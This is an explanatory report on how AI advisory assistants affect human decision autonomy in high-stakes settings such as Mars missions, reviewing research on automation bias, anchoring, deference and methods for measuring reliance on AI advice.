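# How AI Assistants Affect Human Decision-Making Autonomy in High-Stakes Settings

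## What it means for an AI assistant to affect a crew's autonomy

An AI assistant is a system that gives information, diagnoses or recommendations to people who keep the formal authority to decide. Pilots, clinicians and military personnel work with such systems, and space agencies are developing them for crews who will travel too far from Earth to get quick help. The assistant may still determine the decision in practice if the person with formal authority has little time or means to do anything except agree.

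In a hypothetical emergency, carbon dioxide is rising in the cabin of a spacecraft carrying a crew of four to Mars. An alarm gives the level of the gas but not the reason for the rise. Messages between the crew and Earth take twenty minutes each way. The onboard assistant compares the readings and attributes the rise to a failed fan in the scrubber, the machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air. It recommends shutting the scrubber down and replacing the fan, which the commander can approve or refuse. Anderson (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, presented a milder version of this emergency to astronauts and to people who had lived through simulated missions on Earth. In that version a backup scrubber takes over, whereas here the backup cannot keep up.

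### Why space agencies want an assistant on board

Crews on the International Space Station (ISS) rarely face such a fault alone. *Extreme Problem Solving II* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2022) counts more than 80 experts in Mission Control who support the station around the clock. When one of the station's cooling loops shut down in December 2013, people on the ground diagnosed the fault, sent the commands, and told the astronauts to carry on with their normal work.

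Crews near Mars could not get real-time help from Earth. NASA's *Expanding the Human Factors Toolbox* (2025) gives communication delays of up to 22 minutes each way, and blackouts of up to three weeks when Mars passes behind the Sun. During an urgent failure, the crew would have only their own knowledge and the onboard decision-support systems, often with no written procedure for the problem. Google, which is developing a robot with NASA for maintenance and simple medical tasks, makes the same argument, citing a round-trip delay of up to 44 minutes, according to Infobae's *Google y la NASA desarrollan un robot* (2026).

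NASA has asked companies for technology that would let crews diagnose and respond to critical faults without live help, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions*. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) describes a prototype of such technology. The software ranks possible causes, prompts the crew for their observations, sends a robot to inspect the equipment and explains why the ranking changed. The crew may accept, modify, decline or defer its proposals. A demonstration showed that the parts work together, but the researchers have not yet tested whether crews diagnose faults better with it.

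### Crew autonomy and decision autonomy

Spaceflight researchers usually use "autonomy" to mean crew autonomy, which concerns how much the ship depends on Earth. *Promoting Astronaut Autonomy in Human Spaceflight Missions* (Marquez, 2022) defines it as the crew's ability to work more independently from mission control. *High versus Low Crewmember Autonomy during a 105-day Mars Simulation Mission* (Weiss, Cook and Saylor, 2010) uses the word in much the same way, comparing periods of high and low autonomy among six men in a simulator in Moscow.

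Decision autonomy is a person's ability to reach their own judgment and act on it, including by rejecting advice.

The assistant in the cabin increases the crew's autonomy from Houston, because they can act on its recommendation and start the repair at once instead of guessing or waiting forty minutes for an answer. But the same recommendation makes the commander more dependent on the software if she approves the repair because the diagnosis sounds plausible and the gas is still rising. She then does less of the deciding than if she had worked through the readings herself.

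Whether a commander loses autonomy by consulting an AI assistant depends on the comparison. Astronauts today often have little say over how to handle a fault in the vehicle, and Goemaere, Brenning and colleagues (2018), in *Do astronauts benefit from autonomy?*, note that some in the field have treated them as an extension of ground support. A commander who moves from following Houston to consulting an assistant might even gain decision autonomy, if she now sees data that only Houston saw before. But she has less autonomy than a commander with the same data and enough time to reason about it. Mission Control also has many specialists who can disagree with one another before anyone instructs the crew, whereas a single assistant may present one ranking with no dissent.

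### Four things a crew can lose

Formal authority is the easiest to see because it is written down. The commander loses it if the mission rules let the software shut down the scrubber without her approval. Most designers want to prevent that for serious actions. Lopez-Francos and colleagues require the crew's approval for any consequential action, except protective steps that people have approved in advance, such as closing off ventilation. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, would let software handle well-understood routine actions within set limits and leave irreversible decisions to people. Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch*, a commentary written after the Artemis II spacecraft lost contact behind the Moon for about 40 minutes in April 2026, argues for settling these permissions before a crew loses its link to Earth.

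A commander can keep all of that authority and still have no real choice. If the screen offers only "approve" and "cancel", and cancelling leaves her with rising carbon dioxide and no other plan, she has one option. A real choice would include other things she could reasonably do, such as testing the sensor, clearing an air duct or moving everyone to another module. In Anderson's navigation example, software steers the ship around debris and onto a path that adds months to the journey, which the crew might never have picked. Anderson would have the system present several routes with their risks and let the crew choose.

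Independent judgment means forming one's own view of the problem from the evidence. Having more options does not guarantee it. The commander may have five repairs to choose from and take the first on the list without reading the rest. She can also judge independently when she has little choice, for example if she works out the fault herself but the only spare part on board fits the repair the assistant had already proposed.

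Felt autonomy is how much choice and control people report having, usually on a questionnaire. Goemaere and colleagues studied it in a simulated Mars crew, using a psychological theory that defines autonomy as a sense of volition. They distinguish it from independence because a person can take guidance willingly. (Whether deference itself can be autonomous is a harder question, which belongs with the discussion of trust.) Felt autonomy doesn't always match the other three. A commander who approves every recommendation may feel fully in charge, while one who has just correctly overruled the assistant may feel harried by it. A questionnaire therefore cannot replace a test of whether anyone checked the fan.

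### Why a changed decision is not enough

A person can change her mind after advice and keep her autonomy, because good evidence should change decisions. Suppose the commander first suspects a blocked duct. The assistant displays the fan's power record, which shows that the motor stopped an hour ago. She holds a hand to the outlet, feels no air moving, and switches to the assistant's diagnosis.

Now suppose she reads "failed fan" and changes her answer from the duct to the fan without looking at the power record or going near the outlet. An observer who logs only her answers before and after the advice would record the same change in both cases. But if the assistant had been wrong, in the first case she would probably have felt the air moving and stopped, while in the second she would have made no check that could catch the error before the repair.

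During a 2015 incident on the ISS, people acted on a machine's warning and later rejected the explanation it had suggested because the evidence didn't support it. Lopez-Francos and colleagues recount that on January 14, an alarm indicated that toxic ammonia might be leaking into the station, and the crew shut themselves in the Russian segment. Controllers noticed that the signs they would expect from a genuine leak were missing, traced the alarm to a faulty data unit and had the unit restarted. The alarm cleared, and air measurements found no ammonia. Neither the retreat nor the change of explanation looks like a loss of autonomy, since it was sensible to take shelter before anyone knew the cause, and the controllers then investigated it.

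An unchanged decision also doesn't prove that the assistant left the commander's autonomy unaffected. If she suspected the fan from the start, the assistant's agreement may be the reason she stops considering other causes.

### Reliance, deference and error

Researchers use several terms for what people do with automated advice, and the terms overlap enough to cause confusion. There is an example of each in the cabin.

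| Term | Meaning | In the cabin |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Acting on an assistant's output, rightly or wrongly | The commander orders a new fan because the assistant recommended one |
| Deference | Adopting the assistant's answer in place of one's own judgment | She suspects a duct, reads "failed fan" and drops her own idea unexamined |
| Over-reliance | Following advice that is wrong | The fan works, and the crew replace it anyway |
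| Automation bias | The tendency to use automated output as a substitute for checking the evidence | At alarm after alarm she reads the diagnosis and skips the readings beneath it |
| Commission error | Acting on wrong automated advice | The crew shut down a working scrubber to reach the fan, and the gas rises faster |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it | The backup scrubber is failing too, no warning appears, and nobody looks |

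Reliance is a neutral word. A commander who tests the fan, finds it dead and replaces it has relied on the assistant without deferring to it. Reliance counts as over-reliance only when the advice is wrong. By this definition, a commander who never checks anything but happens to receive correct advice has deferred without over-relying. This is slightly awkward, because her habit is just as dangerous when the assistant makes a mistake. The term automation bias covers this habit.

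"Over-reliance" and "commission error" often describe the same event, the first in terms of how a person used the advice and the second in terms of what went wrong. Omission errors are harder to notice because there is no bad recommendation to question afterwards. Parisi and colleagues describe a situation that could produce one, in which the 2013 cooling failure happens again on a ship bound for Mars. A valve has jammed, although the system has commanded it to a safe setting. A crew who took the command as proof of the valve's position would believe the loop was safe while dangerously cold fluid ran through it. That fluid could freeze a heat exchanger and cause an ammonia leak.

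The commander can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a correct diagnosis out of general suspicion. She has then exercised her decision autonomy, but the air keeps getting worse.

### What makes the setting high-stakes

Advice in the cabin matters more than advice about which film to watch because the crew have little time and few ways to check it, and the harm may be severe or irreversible. High levels of carbon dioxide also impair the thinking of the people who have to find the fault.

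Parisi and colleagues draw a similar list from the cooling failure. People dealing with an unexpected fault have imperfect information, limited time and limited resources, and they do not at first understand what caused it. In the Mars version of the timeline, the crew would have to sort through more than 30 alarms in the first half hour, and a mistake at any of several points could end the mission or kill them. Throughout the real event, one more failure would have left the station with no cooling.

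Vera (2025) adds in the NASA presentation *From Space to Street* that a Mars crew could not evacuate and would get no new supplies in transit. Vera also reports an average of 1.7 incidents a year on the ISS that needed urgent diagnosis. At that rate, a three-year mission would have about five, but a Mars ship would be a different vehicle, so the number could be much higher or lower.

The shortage of ways to check is the condition most specific to advice. If the assistant bases its diagnosis on a faulty sensor, looking at that sensor's display again will repeat the error. The commander needs a separate source, such as a hand at the outlet or a portable gas meter, and enough time to use it. These conditions vary by profession, since a clinician can often order a second test but a pilot on final approach cannot pause to think.

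### Who is worried, and who expects more control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI by more than 100 experts, lists risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of AI. It defines autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, which has two parts. Authenticity is having values and motives that are one's own and do not come from manipulation or deception. Agency is having the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Both depend on competence, which covers understanding, planning and self-regulation.

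Under this framework, the main danger in the cabin is to the commander's competence. Her values are intact, since she wants her crew to live, but she may not understand the fault well enough for the choice to be hers. Bengio and colleagues argue that automation bias undermines competence by discouraging people from reasoning and verifying, and that authenticity and agency then weaken as well. They cite aviation and monitoring studies in which people using older, non-AI automation made errors of both omission and commission, and more recent evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. They also acknowledge that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for people working with AI and little long-term evidence. Much of the discussion concerns chatbots and AI companions rather than settings like a spacecraft. The evidence shows that the risk is credible,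 but not how large it would be for a trained crew.

Anderson worries that crews who rely on an assistant for months may gradually lose the problem-solving skills they would need when it fails.

Others expect assistants to give crews more control. Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson interviewed three astronauts and twelve spaceflight specialists for *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*, and they treat voice assistants as a way to support astronaut autonomy. One astronaut wanted ready access to data and functions, without having to ask mission control even to change a visor display. In Universe Today's *Astronauts on Long Missions Will Need Personal AI Assistants*, Oliver Bensch made a similar case for METIS, an assistant meant to make future Mars crews more autonomous. METIS links its answers to the stored information behind them so that a crew can verify them.

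Much of this disagreement disappears once the two kinds of autonomy are separated. The astronaut with the visor wanted independence from the ground, which is crew autonomy, and a good onboard assistant would very likely provide it. Bengio and colleagues worry about the user's own judgment. The links in METIS can protect the commander's judgment, but only if she has time to open them and the stored information is correct. Several of the specialists Bensch and colleagues interviewed had a more basic objection about reliability. One engineer said that equipment in space operations has to work ten times out of ten, and an instructor would keep an assistant in a supporting role, away from spacewalks, until its answers were reliable.

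## How a recommendation changes a decision

Suppose an assistant does become reliable enough for the cabin. It displays "failed fan", and a few minutes later the commander approves the repair. In those minutes, the recommendation may affect where she looks, which cause she considers first, what further evidence she seeks and which action takes her the least effort. At each point she can defer to the advice or learn from it by using it to find evidence or reasons and judging them herself.

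### Where people look

The scrubber produces dozens of readings, and once the assistant points to the fan, the commander will probably check the fan's readings first. Directing her attention may be the most useful thing an assistant does, since she can't study everything while the gas is rising. But it also draws her away from the ducts and the sensors.

A cue that points to a location can strongly influence people even when it is wrong. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) describes an experiment in which people searched for a target while a headset laid cues over their view. Most of the cues were right. When a cue pointed to the wrong location, participants made errors on about 92% of trials, and the researchers attribute most of those errors to people following the cue. Icons, another type of cue, were less compelling. When an icon was wrong, participants made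 errors on 60% of trials, and the researchers attribute about half of these to the cue and the rest to the participants' own searching. Visual search is a much simpler task than diagnosis, so the 92% figure should not be used to estimate how often a commander would follow a wrong diagnosis.

If the commander looks where the assistant directs her but reads the fan's power record herself, she is learning rather than deferring. Her decision falls somewhere between the two if she checks the fan carefully and correctly sees that it has stopped, but never looks at the electrical fault that stopped it. She has judged the evidence herself, but the assistant selected it.

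Research on the problem started in aviation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) credits the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka with introducing the term "automation bias" in a 1996 book chapter. Mosier and Skitka treated the bias as a mental shortcut, and so as a fault in how people decide. Other researchers were meanwhile studying complacency, the poor monitoring of a machine that usually works, and treated it as a fault of attention.

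Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both sets of studies and argued that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. On their account, the commander could act on a wrong diagnosis because she never opened the power record, or because she opened it but didn't take in that it contradicted the screen. The second possibility is important because it means a person can check and still miss the error.

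The review is dated in one respect, since it predates assistants that can argue for their recommendations in fluent prose, but its distinction between kinds of failure remains more relevant. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) studied what happens when an aid first fails after a long run of working correctly. They linked automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice.

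### The starting point for a judgment

Advice can also shift a judgment through anchoring, in which the first figure or idea people encounter pulls their later judgment towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration in 1974. People watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median guess was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

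The number on the wheel had nothing to do with the question, so any movement towards it was a mistake, but moving towards an assistant's estimate may be sensible because the estimate usually carries some information. If two estimates are independent and about equally accurate, their average will usually beat either one alone. Measuring whether people move further towards good advice than towards bad is therefore more useful than measuring whether they move at all.

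Rosbach and colleagues tested this with 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of tissue, a figure laboratories need before they run genetic tests on a sample. They first did this alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with a working AI system that gave its own percentage, marked the cells it had detected and showed example images as an explanation. The system was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

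With no time limit, the AI reduced the experts' average error from about 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. The researchers counted automation bias only when an expert had been right alone, received a wrong prediction and changed to a wrong answer. An answer was right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumor cells, the minimum for one common type of DNA test. Automation bias occurred in 38 of 560 judgments, or about 7%. In 29 others, experts corrected a wrong first judgment after receiving correct advice. Switching to the AI's side of the 25% line therefore did slightly more harm than good, even though the estimates became more accurate on average.

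The researchers measured anchoring with a statistical model that predicted each expert's final estimate from their first estimate and the AI's prediction. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44, so an expert who first said 20% and then saw a prediction of 40% would typically end up a little below 30%.

This example also shows how closely the two biases are related. The expert moved less than halfway to the AI's figure, which is moderate anchoring. But she crossed the 25% line, so if her first answer was right, the same movement also counts as automation bias. The study measures the two biases separately, but it doesn't establish that they are separate mental processes.

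A weight of 0.44 does not prove that anything went wrong. Rosbach and colleagues note that giving independent advice about half the weight is generally rational, and that people tend to give it only about 30%. Their appendix shows that experts gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's initial estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This suggests that the experts learned a good deal from the advice, since they could often tell good predictions from bad ones, but that even bad predictions swayed them somewhat.

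However, this comparison lacks a control group that judged the images twice without AI. Experts vary a lot on this task, and someone whose first estimate was badly off would probably come closer to the truth on a second look anyway, which would also bring them closer to an accurate prediction. Some of the 38 harmful changes could also be ordinary inconsistency. I expect a control group would shrink both effects but probably not remove them, because the predictions strongly influenced the experts' estimates.

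More experienced people relied less on the AI. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its prediction and 1 means adopting it, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. It also fell by 0.03 with each extra point of confidence (out of five) in the unaided estimate, though this result was borderline statistically significant. Reliance rose by 0.08 with each extra point of confidence in the AI-assisted estimate. The researchers suggest that people rely more on the AI when it reassures them, but people may instead feel surer because their answer ended up near the AI's. Time pressure also increased reliance.

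We can't tell from an expert's final estimate how she reached it. If she moves from 20% to 29% because the AI's markings reveal tumor cells she had overlooked, she has learned something about the tissue. Another expert may choose the midpoint between her own estimate and the AI's without looking at the image again.

### Which evidence people look for

Once the commander has a first idea, she has to decide what else to find out. Without advice, she would ask why carbon dioxide is rising, but after the recommendation she may ask only whether the fan has failed. That question is quicker to answer, but if she looks only for signs of a failed fan, she may miss a blocked duct. If the assistant also gives reasons for its diagnosis, she may stop looking for her own.

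Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, studied the effect of reasons in an unusual setting, where there were no facts to check. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas of the "trolley problem" type, in which one must decide, for example, whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered without any outside influence. Others answered after hearing one of three sources:

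- six people on a video call, secretly working for the researchers, who all gave the same answer
- a supposed AI that gave only an answer
- the same supposed AI with a sentence or two of philosophical justification

The "AI" was a hidden operator playing recordings of a synthetic voice. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, each source gave an answer that the researchers expected participants to find morally objectionable.

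The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the six humans did, and significantly more than the AI that gave only answers. On the researchers' index, where a lower score means more conformity, the averages were 1.12 for the human group, 1.23 for the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 for the AI that gave only answers. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, but each group had only about 40 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

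The paper probably describes its conformity index wrongly, which makes the numbers less reliable than they look. It defines the index as the distance from a set of "predicted" answers, which it takes from the control group, and treats closeness to those answers as conformity. But the control group heard no advice, so closeness to its answers should mean *less* conformity. If the description is literally correct, the ranking is reversed. The interviews fit the ranking as published, however, since people who heard the bare AI called it soulless or badly trained and said they kept to their own views.

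The comparison with humans is also uneven, because one AI gave arguments while six people gave only answers, so it can't show whether an AI's argument persuades more than the same argument from a person.

Participants gave every answer twice, once aloud and once on a private form. In the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the private ones. The figure was 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% with the AI that gave none. Venerina and colleagues conclude that people went along with the humans in public to avoid disapproval, whereas the AI's reasoning changed their minds.

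A person who changes their mind after hearing an AI's recommendation can still be deferring to it. One participant recalled the AI pointing out that everyone in the dilemma was in the same position, so saving five might be right. A person can weigh that reason and reject it. Another participant agreed that the AI knew more about morality than they did, which is a reason to adopt its answer without weighing anything. Both would write the same thing on the private form, so the form wouldn't distinguish them. A third heard only the AI's answer, without reasons, and its disagreement made them wonder whether they had misread the question. They went back to it and decided that their own answer was better.

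### The option that takes the least effort

A commander who doubts the assistant's diagnosis still has to act on that doubt. If approving the diagnosis takes one press but refusing it means entering another, the screen's design favors approval.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this kind of effort in an experiment with 2,784 online workers in the United States. The workers saw tables from company reports and a greenhouse gas emissions figure presented as an AI's output, and they had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures and put errors in some of them. Half of the workers could reject a figure with a click, while the others also had to find and type in the right value.

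People who had to supply the right value rejected fewer figures. They accepted more wrong figures but also changed fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for workers' characteristics. The paper's abstract emphasizes only that the extra effort made people accept more errors.

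When rejecting an assistant's advice takes extra effort, people are less likely to reject it, whether it is good or bad. The harm this does depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how serious its errors are. If the assistant is nearly always right, making its advice harder to reject could raise the average accuracy of decisions in the cabin while letting through the one mistake that endangers the crew.

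The results don't show why people rejected fewer figures. Some may have clicked "correct" to avoid typing, which is deference. The requirement may have led others to check the figure, because they looked for a replacement value, found none and realized the original was right.

Beck and colleagues also found that people often missed errors because they lacked the knowledge to recognize them. Workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules, even though the rules were on the screen. A small bonus for the best performers made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, which is evidence against the idea that people form a lasting view of an assistant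 in the first few minutes.

Among the 1,230 workers who had filled in a survey about their attitudes toward AI, those who were more skeptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

### Biased hiring advice and the claim about autonomy

When the options are equally good, the one an assistant recommends is also the easiest to choose. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) set up such a choice and drew a strong conclusion about autonomy from it.

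In one experiment, 528 people screened résumés online for 16 occupations. In each round, they had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Two White and two non-White candidates were equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Having to pick three prevented participants from dividing their choices evenly between the two groups. They completed the first round without AI and three more with recommendations from a simulated AI, which was neutral in one round and favored one racial group moderately or completely in the others.

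For high-status jobs, people working alone favored the White candidates 49% of the time, and neutral AI recommendations did not change this. The figure rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices did not differ significantly from its preferences. A biased AI could therefore largely determine the racial makeup of a shortlist that a person had formally chosen.

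Wilson and colleagues argue that biased recommendations limit human autonomy, which they define as the capacity to act on one's own beliefs, values, motivations and reasons. They argue that a biased recommendation influences people in a way they can't see, which weakens their ability to reflect on their decisions. They also make this case in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*.

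I don't think the data establish this. The experiment did not measure reflection or collect participants' reasons for each choice. Because the candidates were equally good, using the recommendation to break a tie was reasonable from the participant's point of view. Similarly, a commander choosing between two equally good repairs has hardly given up her judgment if she picks the one the assistant lists first. The AI never recommended the unsuitable candidate, so nobody had to choose between its advice and clear evidence against it.

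But most people would reject a tie-breaker that consistently favors one race if they noticed it, and those who follow one without noticing are carrying out a policy that isn't theirs. Some participants also seem to have misjudged the AI's effect on them. Those who called the recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favor White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-White ones. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, and participants rated the recommendations only once, at the end. Still, it is hard to describe someone who follows advice they consider poor as acting on their own reasons.

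The study gives good evidence of influence and of unfair results, but weaker evidence that people lost autonomy. A better test would record each person's choice before and after the advice, then tell them about the bias and see whether they wanted to change their final choice. It could also make the recommended candidate slightly worse than the alternative, so that following the AI would mean choosing the weaker candidate.

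### Experts and people with nothing at stake

Most of these results come from lay people doing tasks in which a mistake hurt nobody. Beck and colleagues paid online workers £1.95 to check emissions tables. Wilson and colleagues asked participants to choose among invented candidates, and discarded the 15% of original rounds in which participants picked the unsuitable one. Venerina and colleagues used hypothetical dilemmas. Only the pathology study tested experts on a task from their own work, but no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

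The type of participant probably affects how much automation bias an experiment finds. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares experiments that did and did not find this bias. Five of those that found it used online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. Three others tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of it. The four that found no automation bias all tested experts on tasks suited to them. The survey attributes this pattern to online workers having little incentive to review advice properly. However, many of the studies that found the bias also asked people to predict future events, which is difficult for anyone, so the type of participant may not be the whole explanation.

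People also resist advice more often than the term "automation bias" suggests. The pathologists switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 judgments. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US military cadets at West Point with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

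## How researchers measure influence and over-reliance

Researchers need to know what a person would have decided without advice to show that the person accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice, as the West Point study did. They can't observe this once the person has seen the advice, so they estimate it, imperfectly, from the decisions of other people who get no advice or from the same person's answer just before seeing it.

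### Comparing people with and without advice

The simplest design randomly assigns people to work with or without the assistant, so a reliable difference between the groups' averages is an effect of the advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which 853 people could decline to answer. With no money at stake, those without advice declined about 35% of the time and those with advice about 1%. Paying people for accuracy raised the rate among those with advice only to 7%. A study that forced everyone to answer would have missed this effect, which matters in high-stakes settings where "I don't know yet" may be the right response to an alarm.

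The design is limited because it measures only average effects. Suppose 20% of commanders with an assistant replace a working fan, compared with 10% of commanders without an assistant. The advice has doubled the error rate, but the researcher can't identify the commanders it misled, because some of those who replaced the fan would have done so without the advice. Opposite effects can also cancel out. If the advice prevents ten commanders from making the error and leads ten others to make it, the two groups will have the same error rate.

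### Asking for a judgment first

Most researchers therefore have each person answer, see the advice and answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that 20 used some version of this procedure. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that the first answer is essential. Without it, a researcher can't distinguish a physician who abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the AI's advice from one who would have missed the disease anyway.

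But asking for a first judgment may itself reduce deference. A commander who has typed "blocked duct" has already looked at the readings, and she may not want to back down. If so, the experiment will understate how much she would defer on a ship where the alarm and the diagnosis arrive together. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments and found that people mostly stuck to their first answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if the AI was correct, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. Some of this may be ordinary stubbornness, and some may come from having committed to an answer.

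Researchers can separate the two by varying whether people see the advice before or after making their own judgment. In one experiment in that pool, on predicting whether offenders would be rearrested, researchers randomly assigned some people to see the algorithm's prediction immediately and others to make their own first. Berger and colleagues used only the people who judged first. Adding a group that answers twice without advice would show how often people change their minds on a second look. The pathology study lacked this comparison.

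### Showing the advice from the start

Four of the 22 experiments in the review showed the advice straight away, at least in part. This is closer to how a crew would receive a diagnosis, and it doesn't prompt people to think before they see the advice. But the researcher sees only one answer, and if it matches the assistant's, the person may have deferred or reached the same conclusion independently.

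A person and an assistant will often agree even when neither has influenced the other. Suppose a crew member diagnosing faults with two possible causes is right 70% of the time, and an assistant is right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 66% of cases before either has heard from the other. A study that shows participants the advice from the start therefore also needs an unaided group, to measure how much agreement would occur without the advice.

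### Seeding errors

These designs can measure over-reliance only if the assistant is sometimes wrong. A good assistant may make no mistakes in a short session, so experimenters include some on purpose. They can invent the errors, as Beck and colleagues did with their emissions figures, or select cases that a real system got wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model that was right 86% of the time. They chose the 16 reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them. Using the model's real errors makes for a better test than inventing some, because invented errors may be easier to spot. However, because the model was wrong more often than usual, participants' accuracy in the study is a poor guide to their accuracy in ordinary use. Those who got plain advice were right 55.5% of the time before seeing it and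 53.9% after. By a rough calculation, people with the same habits would have reached about 65% on reviews where the model performed as usual.

Frequent errors also make people suspicious. A commander who catches three bad diagnoses in an hour will check the next one. A single error after months of good advice would be a more realistic test, but it yields only one observation per person, and a mission simulation has only a few participants.

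When a study includes enough wrong advice, researchers can report results separately for correct and wrong advice. This helps them avoid the common mistake of treating a greater willingness to follow advice as better judgment about when to follow it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one format of advice and 3.8 with another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results are consistent with explanations making people slightly more willing to follow any advice, right or wrong, which raises the overall rate as long as most of the advice is right.

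### Measuring a shift in a number

When the judgment is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the commander estimates that the cabin has 40 minutes of breathable air left. The assistant estimates 60, and she settles on 55. Her weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.75, which means she moved three quarters of the way from her estimate to the assistant's.

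Whether she was wise to give the advice a weight of 0.75 depends on how much air there really was, but the weight is the same either way. If the true figure was 65 minutes, the advice cut her error from 25 minutes to 10. If it was 45, the advice doubled her error from 5 minutes to 10, and the crew are now counting on air they don't have.

The fraction can also be misleading when the two estimates start close together. If she says 58, the assistant says 60 and she ends on 62, her weight of advice is 2, although she barely changed her mind. If both start at 60, the formula divides by zero. A group's mean may also match no individual's score. For example, the mean is 0.5 if half the group ignored the advice and half copied it.

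Comparing weights between experiments is even harder. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites several studies in which people discounted advice that was far from their own view, and one in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it. Two experiments could therefore report different weights only because the advice in one was further from people's own views. Weights are also harder to interpret when there are two advisers. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people make a forecast, see advice and then make a final forecast, and in some rounds the advice comes from both a company's AI and a personal one. If both recommend a higher figure and the person raises theirs, the simple formula can't show how much each AI contributed to the change.

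### Measuring a changed choice

People can't move partway from one diagnosis to another, so researchers count how often they switch. Suppose a crew member diagnoses 100 faults, each with two possible causes. She gets 70 right on her own, and the assistant gets 90 right. She answers before and after seeing the assistant's diagnosis, and never changes an answer that the assistant agrees with.

| Right before the advice | Cases | She adopts the assistant's answer | Right at the end |
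|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 63 | No disagreement | 63 |
| Only the assistant | 27 | 24 | 24 |
| Only the crew member | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Neither | 3 | No disagreement | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 29 | 89 |

The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which a person changes to the assistant's answer. Here they disagree 34 times and she switches 29 times, so it is 29/34, or 85%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) leaves out cases of initial agreement when it assesses reliance, because they don't clearly show whether anyone relied on the system. The switch fraction needs no answer key, as *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out, so researchers could use it for real faults whose cause nobody established. The drawback is that being corrected and being misled both count as a switch.

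Schemmer and colleagues split the switches with two measures:

- Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person starts out wrong and the advice is correct. It is the share in which she adopts the advice, here 24/27, or 89%.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which she starts out right and the advice is wrong. It is the share in which she keeps her own answer, here 2/7, or 29%.

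With the assistant, her accuracy rises from 70% to 89%, but she would have scored 90% by approving everything without looking. The assistant made ten errors. She had the right answer to seven of those cases on her own, but kept it in only two after hearing the advice. If the agency relies on a person to catch the assistant's mistakes, that drop from seven to two matters, even though it lowers her overall accuracy by only five percentage points.

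Sticking to her first answer every time would have put her back at 70%. She needed to know in which seven disagreements to keep her own answer. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance obscures this. It requires people to follow advice when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong, even if they couldn't have told which it was from the information they had.

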